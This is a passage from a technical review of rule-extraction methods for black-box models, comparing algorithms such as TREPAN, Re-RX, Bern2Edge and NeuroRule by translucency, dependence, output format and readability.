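A program can print the same rules as a list, a tree or a table, but changing the format after extraction does not let the rules express more. Mues and colleagues extract rules in one step and choose how to display them in another. *On the Design of PSyKE* (Sabbatini, Ciatto and colleagues, 2021) presents a software platform that writes the result of every extraction algorithm in Prolog, a programming language based on first-order logic. The five algorithms it supports, including TREPAN, ITER and CART, produce rules about the features of a single case, so these rules cannot describe an applicant's guarantors even when they are written in Prolog.

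The kind of condition is much harder to change afterwards. If the black box has a slanted boundary and CART approximates it with a staircase, rewriting the staircase will not recover the original line. That would take a new search with a method that allows weighted sums. TREPAN searches for M-of-N conditions while it grows the tree, so they affect which queries it sends to the black box.

The overview by Martens and colleagues includes two genetic algorithms, which improve candidate rules by recombining them over many rounds. REX produces fuzzy rules, and GEX produces propositional ones. A third genetic algorithm, G-REX, can produce several types of rule, but the user has to choose the type before the search begins.

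A classification by output format should record the kind of condition as a property of the algorithm or its settings. The choice between a list, a tree and a table is usually made in the last step of extraction. Automata are an exception because they have memory, which a list of conditions on a fixed set of features cannot replace.

### Overlap, coverage and order

Readers often can't tell from a format's name whether two rules can apply to the same case, whether every case has a rule, or whether they have to go through the rules in order.

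| Arrangement | Can rules overlap? | Does every case have a rule? | Does the order of the rules matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unordered rules | possibly | not necessarily | no |
| Ordered list | yes, but the first match decides | not necessarily | yes |
| Decision tree | no | yes | no |
| Table with mutually exclusive rules | no | only if the table is complete | no |

*On the Design of PSyKE* classifies the output of both ITER and GridEx, a later hypercube method, as a rule list. This label does not show that only GridEx covers every possible case.

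Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, distinguish harmless overlap, where both rules give the same answer, from negative overlap, where they give different answers. Their test for negative overlap works as follows:

1. Take two rules with different answers.
2. Combine their conditions with known facts about which cases are possible, for example that an unemployed person cannot have a salary above 50,000.
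3. Use a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to search for a case that meets everything.
4. If such a case exists, the rules conflict.

For 20 rules, this takes at most 190 checks. One further check shows whether any possible case would fall through to the default.

Sabbatini and Calegari think that overlap can be ignored in practice, because extracted rules usually either do not overlap or have confidence values that determine which rule applies. But confidence values do not make the rules easier to use as explanations. Suppose one rule accepts applicants with high savings, and another, with higher confidence, rejects applicants who have defaulted before. The bank accepts a woman with high savings and no earlier default. "High savings" is not a sufficient explanation for this decision, since the bank would have rejected her if she had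 defaulted.

Siala and colleagues also found that widely used rule-learning tools produce rule sets with negative overlap, redundancy or both. Many pedagogical methods use a direct rule learner, so their rule sets could have the same faults. Anchors does not prevent negative overlap either, because its rules allow some exceptions, and two rules with different predictions can overlap on those exceptions.

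Mues and colleagues restrict themselves to tables with mutually exclusive columns partly because these make contradictions (columns with two decisions) and gaps (columns with none) easy to see. Vanthienen, Mues and Timmermans showed that a program can build a complete and consistent table even when the extracted patterns contain such anomalies. To complete the table, the program must fill every gap, but the decisions it adds are not evidence about the black box. If the model is still available, it is better to query it for cases in those columns.

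A default answer also hides gaps in the rules' coverage. If the rules cover 70% of applicants and the default rejects the rest, a rejected applicant cannot tell whether a rule covers her case. Sabbatini and Calegari recommend measuring coverage separately, either on a data set or on cases sampled from the whole input space. They note that a simple rule with perfect accuracy is useless if it applies only to a tiny region of that space.

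*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek et al., 2026) proposes keeping a record of the black box's observed answers alongside the extracted rules. The rules must agree with every recorded answer, and an algorithm revises them when a new observation contradicts them. The proposal gives no guarantee for unobserved cases, but a user who can trace each rule to its supporting observations can see where the rules have little evidence, which a default answer would hide.

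Order makes a rule look simpler than it is. Sabbatini and Calegari extracted six rules with CART from a model that predicts returns on the Istanbul stock exchange. One of them is:

- if EU is above −0.00, EU is above 0.01 and EM is at most 0.01, predict 0.01

EU and EM are the returns of two stock indices. The first condition is redundant, since a value above 0.01 is also above zero. In an ordered version of the rules, this rule becomes "if EM is at most 0.01, predict 0.01", which is correct only when none of the four rules before it applies. The original set contains 16 conditions. An unordered version without redundant conditions would contain 13 and the ordered version contains 6, and both make the same predictions as the original.

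Sabbatini and Calegari argue that any list, tree or table has an equivalent unordered list with the same number of rules. This holds only if a single rule may contain "or". Suppose an ordered list has five rules before its default, each with three conditions, and all 15 conditions concern different features. The default applies when at least one condition fails in each of the five rules. Expressing the default using only "and" within each rule takes 3⁵ = 243 rules.

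### Tests with users

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), by Huysmans, Dejaeger, Mues, Vanthienen and Baesens, reports an experiment in which inexperienced users solved problems with decision tables, binary decision trees, propositional rules and oblique rules. The researchers measured the users' accuracy, response time and confidence. Tables did significantly better than the other formats on all three measures, and in a vote after the test users clearly preferred them for ease of use.

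Martens and colleagues, who described the experiment before its publication, add that users gave far fewer correct answers with the more complex models, whatever the format. They conclude that rule extraction should produce only small models. This is sensible for readability, but a small rule set whose predictions often differ from the black box's would mislead users about how the black box behaves.

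Both kinds of rule appeared as text, so the experiment compared layouts as well as rule languages. The difference in layout may partly explain the advantage of tables. With the Benelux table, a credit officer needs to check only four of the seven features to decide on a client of more than three years who has low savings, works outside one particular economic sector and wants a loan for a second-hand car. Without the table, she has to find a failed condition in each of the five original rules before she can apply the default.

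Four of the five researchers had already recommended decision tables in the 2004 credit-scoring paper, so independent evidence would be especially useful. The available findings do not all agree. *The Comprehension of Knowledge Bases as a Factor of Effectiveness of Expert Systems* tested four formats in DEX, a program for building expert systems: tables of rules, decision trees, three-dimensional graphs and the weights of individual criteria. Users rated the trees clearly above the other formats on seven-point scales. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) also found trees more comprehensible than rules.

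The conflict between tables and trees may be smaller than it looks. Mues and colleagues recommend tables whose conditions are arranged as a tree, which the user works through from top to bottom. The DEX tables may have lacked this structure.

The evidence on size is also mixed. In 2017, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that longer models were harder for people to simulate, which fits the earlier result. Allahyari and Lavesson found that users sometimes considered larger trees more comprehensible, possibly because the small trees conflicted with what the users already knew. People may apply a short rule correctly and still doubt it because it ignores something they consider important.

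### Why no readability score compares formats

A readability score would let a program choose between rule sets automatically. Sabbatini and Calegari examined what such a score would need and concluded that nobody has a satisfactory one for individual rules. Rule counts vary with the notation, and so can the number of times a rule set mentions a feature:

| Version | Rules | Mentions of a feature | Fixed values |
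|---|---|---|---|
| If purpose = cash, reject; if purpose = car, reject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| If purpose = cash or purpose = car, reject | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| If purpose is in {cash, car}, reject | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The last two versions require the same work from a reader, who has to compare the loan's purpose with two values. The counts therefore measure how concise the notation is, which is not quite the same as how easy it is to understand.

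Sabbatini and Calegari suggest that M-of-N rules become harder to read as either M or N grows. They find 1-of-5 easier than 3-of-5 or 1-of-10, but see no clear way to rank 5-of-9 against 4-of-10. A 5-of-5 rule is probably easier than 3-of-5 despite its larger M, because it is an ordinary rule in which all five conditions must hold.

The difficulty grows when the "then" part of a rule can be a formula. In the Istanbul experiment, one of the black boxes was a linear regression with seven inputs. Fidelity here is the R² score between the rules and the black box:

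| Method | Rules | Prediction in each rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CART | 6 | constant | 0.78 |
| GridEx | 7 | constant | 0.61 |
| CReEPy | 2 | linear formula or constant | 0.93 |
| GridREx | 1 | linear formula | 1.00 |

GridREx is the most readable by number of rules, but its single rule is a linear formula that matches the linear regression almost perfectly, so it is practically the regression itself. A user who could not understand the regression will not get much help from this rule, though CART's six constants might help her. GridREx also leaves part of the input space without a prediction.

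Sabbatini and Calegari suggest that, for now, users could assign a readability weight to each type of rule, and a program could multiply that weight by predictive performance and coverage. Suppose a set of propositional rules has a fidelity of 0.80, an oblique set has 0.96, and both cover every case. A user who gives propositional rules a weight of 1 and oblique rules 0.5 gets scores of 0.80 and 0.48, so she should choose the propositional set. An engineer who is used to weighted sums might give oblique rules 0.9, which raises their score to 0.86, so he should choose the oblique set. The score can help choose a format for a particular user, but it cannot rank formats for everyone.

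## The same algorithms under each scheme

The table below classifies ten methods by translucency and by the three criteria of scope, dependence and output format. Output format belongs to both schemes because the ADT taxonomy includes it as expressive power. Most of the translucency and scope labels come from Martens and colleagues. El Mekkaoui and colleagues call validity interval analysis eclectic, and the translucency labels for ALBA and ALPA come from the titles of the papers that introduced them. A dagger marks a label inferred from the method's steps. The dependence column describes requirements in plain words because no source uses them as classes.

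| Method | Translucency | Scope | Dependence | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MofN | decompositional† | classification† | weights of a network with nearly on-off units | M-of-N rules, some with weights |
| TREPAN | pedagogical | classification | answers for chosen inputs | tree with M-of-N conditions |
| Validity interval analysis | eclectic | classification† | weights of a feedforward network | propositional rules |
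| SVM+Prototypes | decompositional | classification | support vectors | propositional rules or ellipsoids |
| Fung's method | decompositional | classification | a linear boundary and its position | propositional rules |
| ITER | pedagogical | both | answers for chosen inputs | propositional rules |
| ALBA | decompositional | classification† | support vectors | tree or rule list |
| ALPA | pedagogical | both | confidence scores | tree or rule list |
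| Re-RX | pedagogical | classification | a network that the method can train and prune | nested rules ending in oblique conditions |
| inTrees | decompositional† | both† | paths of decision trees | ordered list of propositional rules |

### Pairs that each scheme separates

Ten methods form 45 pairs. Translucency separates 29 pairs and puts the other 16 in the same class, 10 in the decompositional class and 6 in the pedagogical class. Dependence puts only two pairs in the same class, TREPAN with ITER and SVM+Prototypes with ALBA.

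That comparison makes dependence look more useful than it is, because the dependence column has a different entry for nearly every method. It therefore separates nearly every pair but groups few methods together. If dependence recorded only whether a method can run on the model's final answers, TREPAN and ITER would get a "yes" and the other eight a "no", which would separate just 16 pairs. Which pairs each criterion separates is more useful to know than how many.

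TREPAN and ALPA are both pedagogical, but they differ in dependence because only ALPA needs confidence scores. Martens and colleagues classify both SVM+Prototypes and Fung's method as decompositional. Both handle classification and can produce boxes with a condition on every feature. Only dependence shows that Fung's method will not work on an SVM with a curved boundary.

Translucency distinguishes MofN from validity interval analysis better than dependence on the black box does. Both algorithms need a neural network's weights, so their dependence entries look similar. But MofN extracts approximate rules unit by unit, while validity interval analysis proves rules for the network as a whole.

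Neither scheme distinguishes well between SVM+Prototypes and ALBA, because none of the columns records how a method searches for its rules. The two methods have the same published translucency label, scope and requirement, and both can produce propositional rules. But SVM+Prototypes draws boxes around cluster centres, while ALBA generates new cases near the support vectors and trains a rule learner on them.

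### Re-RX: a pedagogical method that prunes a network

Martens and colleagues call Re-RX pedagogical in both their table and their text. The method keeps conditions on discrete features, such as the purpose of a loan, apart from conditions on continuous ones, such as income, to make the rules easier to read. In their outline, it works as follows:

1. Train a neural network on all the features and prune it.
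2. Keep the features that survive pruning and the training cases that the pruned network classifies correctly.
3. Learn rules for these cases from the discrete features alone. If no discrete features survive, separate the classes with a weighted sum of the continuous features and stop.
4. Select every rule that covers more than a set share of the cases and has an error above a set limit.
5. Refine each selected rule by running the whole algorithm again on the cases it covers, with the discrete features it has not yet used. If none remain, separate the cases with a weighted sum of the continuous features.

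Suppose the pruned network classifies 900 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly, and the user sets the limits for coverage and error at 10% each. A rule that covers 300 of the 900 and is wrong about 60 of them has a coverage of 33% and an error of 20%, so Re-RX refines it. A rule that covers 45 and is wrong about 9 has the same error but a coverage of only 5%, so Re-RX leaves it unchanged.

In the credit-scoring example from Re-RX, the four branches that share one weighted sum refine the same starting rule, which covers people who have been clients for less than five years and want something other than a private loan.

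Re-RX seems better labelled "eclectic" than "pedagogical", because it looks inside the network without writing rules for single units. Its pruning step changes the inside of the network and determines which features the rules may contain. DEDEC, which is eclectic, similarly uses the weights to choose inputs for a rule learner. The argument for calling Re-RX "pedagogical" is that its rule learner never uses a weight or the output of a hidden unit.

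Another problem is that step 5 reruns the whole algorithm, including step 1, so every refinement trains a new network on part of the data. The finished rule set may depend on several networks, and it is unclear which of them a fidelity score should refer to. Step 2 also discards the cases that the network gets wrong. In the example, the rules are built without the 100 misclassified applicants, so they are likely to be a poor guide to the first network's mistakes. Re-RX is therefore better suited to producing an accurate rule set than to auditing an existing network.

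Re-RX's dependence on the network's internals is a practical problem for a bank that rents its model, because the bank cannot prune it. The bank could train its own network to imitate the supplier's decisions and run Re-RX on that copy, but the rules would then describe the copy rather than the supplier's model.

### Rules from a distilled student

Gamal El-Din and colleagues make such a copy on purpose in Bern2Edge. They use distillation, in which a large network (the teacher) helps to train a small one (the student), and they extract the rules from the student. With a qualification, the method is pedagogical for the teacher, but it is probably not decompositional for the student.

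The student's training minimises a sum of two errors (plus a penalty that keeps its units within their working range):

(1 − α) · (error on the true labels) + α · T² · (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

The setting T softens the teacher's probabilities, so the student also learns which wrong classes the teacher rated as relatively likely. The setting α determines how much weight the teacher's outputs get in training, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1. For rule extraction on census data, the researchers set α to 0.5, so the student learned from both the correct labels and the teacher's outputs. The method is pedagogical with respect to the teacher because it uses only the teacher's outputs. However, it needs probabilities, so a user who receives only classes could not run it unchanged.

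For the student, the method uses the weights and activation curves of the first hidden layer. It turns each stretch of a curve into a condition that a weighted sum of the features lies between two limits. It then searches for combinations of these conditions and assigns each one the class that the student predicts most often for the training cases it covers. The method does not produce rules for when a unit switches on or trace the signal through later layers. It is eclectic for the student, even in the 1995 sense, because the conditions come from the weights and the search learns from labelled cases.

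Gamal El-Din and colleagues do not use that word. They divide earlier work into pedagogical and decompositional methods, but when they compare results, they put DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE under "decompositional" and Bern2Edge in a separate group.

This comparison also shows why it matters which network counts as the black box. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, the results were:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
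|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge with a teacher | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge without a teacher | 46 | 1.84 | 84.2% | 91.8% |

The version of Bern2Edge without a teacher can only be faithful to its own Bernstein network, so the other version's score presumably also measures fidelity to the student. ECLAIRE's score measures fidelity to an ordinary ReLU network. Because the two methods were imitating different networks, Bern2Edge's higher score does not show that it imitates better. The condition counts are also hard to compare, because one condition in Bern2Edge can combine three features.

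None of these scores measures how well the rules match the teacher. If, hypothetically, the student and the teacher agreed on 95% of cases, rules with 91.8% fidelity to the student could agree with the teacher on between 86.8% and 96.8% of cases. Fidelity was not the researchers' first concern. In a test on the census data, they compared ways of handling the cases that no rule covers. Using the student would have given perfect fidelity on those cases, but they chose a small CART tree with 87.7% fidelity, which was slightly more accurate and needed less hardware.

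The other criteria handle the case more easily, as separate entries for the two networks show:

| Black box | Translucency | Scope | Dependence | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | pedagogical† | classification† | probabilities for the training cases | oblique rules with a tree as fallback |
| Student | eclectic† | classification† | Bernstein units, which require their own training | oblique rules with a tree as fallback |

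The two rows have the same scope and output format but differ in dependence on the black box. Only the teacher's row affects whether someone can run the method, because the method builds the student itself. A translucency classification needs both labels, each with the name of the network it refers to. The same applies to SIRUS and RuleFit when they grow new trees from an existing forest's predictions.

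### What later classifications added and dropped

Many later classifications respond to one of two weaknesses in the ADT taxonomy. Translucency gives little information about how a method finds its rules, and the criteria assume that the black box is a neural network.

The first weakness is severe for recurrent networks. Jacobsson (2005), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, reviewed methods that typically turn such a network into a finite-state machine. In his doctoral thesis of the same title, Jacobsson (2006) lists only one algorithm that ignores the network's internal state, so translucency puts nearly every method in the same place. He keeps five ADT criteria, with portability in place of the training regime, but puts four others ahead of them:

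- rule type, for example a deterministic machine or one whose transitions have probabilities
- quantization, which is how the method groups the hidden units' continuous values into states
- state generation, which is how it finds the states and the transitions between them
- network type and domain

A method's success can depend on how it quantizes the values of the hidden units. If it divides each unit's range from 0 to 1 into three equal parts, two units give 9 cells, which a program can easily examine, but ten units give 59,049. Vector quantization avoids a fixed grid by grouping values that lie close together. The way a method generates states also matters. A search tries every possible input from each state it has found, so it may include states that no real sequence reaches. Sampling records only the transitions that occur as the network processes data, so it may miss rare ones.

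For feedforward networks, El Mekkaoui and colleagues likewise complain that the existing scheme gives no clear overview of how the methods work. They add a criterion for technical approach, with five classes: explore and test, induced models, attribution, optimisation and hybrid. TREPAN presumably belongs with the induced models, because it trains a tree on the network's outputs. Extended to SVMs, this criterion could separate ALBA, which also trains a rule learner, from SVM+Prototypes.

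They also add three criteria from general research on explainable AI:

- application: whether the method works on any model or only on feedforward networks
- design: whether it simplifies the network to make extraction easier ("intrinsic") or leaves the trained network alone ("post-hoc")
- scope: whether the rules explain the whole network or a single case

Under this definition Re-RX is intrinsic, because it prunes the network first. That is more informative than either "pedagogical" or "eclectic".

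El Mekkaoui and colleagues keep all of the ADT criteria, which makes their taxonomy rather crowded. They say that translucency resembles the application criterion and that portability resembles the design criterion, though elsewhere they describe portability as a special case of application. These four criteria mostly record whether a method uses the network's internals and whether it changes the network, and it would be simpler to record those two facts directly.

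*Extended Taxonomy of Rule Extraction Techniques and Assessment of KDRuleEx* (Sethi, Mishra and Mishra, 2012) addresses the second weakness, the assumption of a neural network, by widening the ADT taxonomy to all kinds of rule extraction. Sethi, Mishra and Mishra want measures for both evaluating and categorising techniques. Their keywords still include translucency, accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility, so the extension mixes classes and grades as the original did. They apply it to their own algorithm, KDRuleEx, but this is a fairly weak test of a taxonomy meant to cover every method.

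*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) introduces a new scheme instead of extending the older one. It groups methods by the problem they address, the type of explanation, the kind of data and the type of black box, but not by translucency. Guidotti and colleagues wanted researchers who have a problem, a black box and a preferred type of explanation to be able to look up suitable methods. For that purpose, the type of black box is more useful than how much a method relies on the black box's internal workings.

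Their survey also lists freedom from special training, under the name "generality", as a desirable property alongside accuracy and fidelity, and no longer uses it to sort methods. This seems a step backwards, because whether a method needs special training is known in advance and determines whether someone with an already trained model can use it.

Guidotti and colleagues also consider how much time users have to understand an explanation, and how much they already know. They write that none of the works they reviewed provides real experiments on the time needed. In the wider literature, the 2011 experiment on decision tables, trees and rules did measure response times.

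*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2024) is the most recent and largest of these reviews. It covers 132 extraction methods and 117 methods for the reverse task of building existing knowledge into a model. It classifies them by purpose, operation, input and output data, and type of model, and records whether runnable software exists. None of these criteria measures rule quality. Type of model corresponds roughly to dependence on the black box, and output data to output format. Input data would cover limits such as ITER's need for ordered features.

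Ciatto and colleagues also define which output languages count as symbolic. Such a language must have symbols, a grammar that can combine them in possibly endless ways, and a meaning for every symbol and permitted combination. An automaton meets these conditions, but a fixed-size array of network weights does not. The weighted sum of savings, income, insurance and debt in a Re-RX rule is a borderline case because it follows a grammar and each feature has a meaning, but it is debatable whether the sum has one.

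The terms have kept changing. Schwalbe and Finzel (2023), in *A comprehensive taxonomy for explainable artificial intelligence*, merge the terms of more than 50 surveys. They use "portability" for whether a method needs access to the model's internals, which is close to what the ADT taxonomy calls "translucency".

Current papers on new methods often use a simpler scheme than any of these surveys. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) presents a method for extracting logic rules from deep networks and divides earlier work into pedagogical and decompositional approaches. It claims to combine the efficiency of pedagogical approaches with the faithfulness of decompositional ones. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle created the eclectic class for such combinations in 1995, but neither *NEUROLOGIC* nor the Bern2Edge paper includes it in its account of the field.

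### NeuroRule

Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026), in *NeuroRule*, extract rules from a neural network with a genetic algorithm:

1. Replace the labels of the training cases with the network's predictions. If the data are no longer available, draw random values for each feature between its minimum and maximum, and let the network label the resulting cases.
2. Score each candidate rule set by how often it agrees with the network.
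3. Recombine and mutate the rule sets, and discard any mutation that creates contradictory or redundant conditions.
4. Repeat with the new rule sets.

The paper calls the score in step 2 "accuracy", but it is fidelity. In one experiment, the algorithm also tries to minimise the total number of conditions, and it looks for the best trade-offs between the two aims. Suppose rule set A has 95% fidelity and 20 conditions, B has 93% and 6, and C has 92% and 8. B is better than C on both measures, so the algorithm ranks C lower. Neither A nor B is better than the other on both, so the user can choose between them.

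NeuroRule is pedagogical, its published version handles classification, and it needs the network's answers for chosen inputs. TREPAN has the same three labels. Without the training data, NeuroRule still needs the range of each feature, but this is a requirement about the data, not the black box.

The rules are harder to classify by output format. Kodavanti and colleagues describe them as propositional, but a condition can multiply a feature by a coefficient, raise it to a power or compare it with another feature. For example, a condition could be "age² is greater than 30 × heart rate". This compares two features, so it is not propositional in the narrower sense of comparing each feature with fixed values. It is not oblique either, because the square makes the boundary curved.

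The rules also vote, and each vote is weighted by the rule's coefficient. Suppose a patient meets the conditions of three rules, one for "disease" with a coefficient of 0.6 and two for "healthy" with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. The total for "healthy" is 0.7, so the rule set predicts "healthy" even though the rule with the largest coefficient predicts "disease". A doctor who reads only that rule would misunderstand the prediction, as can happen when someone looks at only one tree in a random forest. The format entry should therefore be something like "weighted rules with non-linear conditions".

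Kodavanti and colleagues report that the rules sometimes outperformed the network, particularly on cases with extreme values that were missing from its training data. They also report only a slight loss when the algorithm used random cases instead of the original data. The first result is useful to a hospital that wants to replace the network, but a hospital that keeps using it gets rules that describe it less faithfully.

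NeuroRule fits the older categories once a new output format is added, but those categories do not show how it differs from earlier work. GEX, a genetic algorithm from 2004, is also pedagogical, handles classification and produces propositional rules. Grouping by technical approach would probably put both under optimisation. A reader would have to look at what each algorithm optimises to learn that NeuroRule can also search for shorter rule sets.
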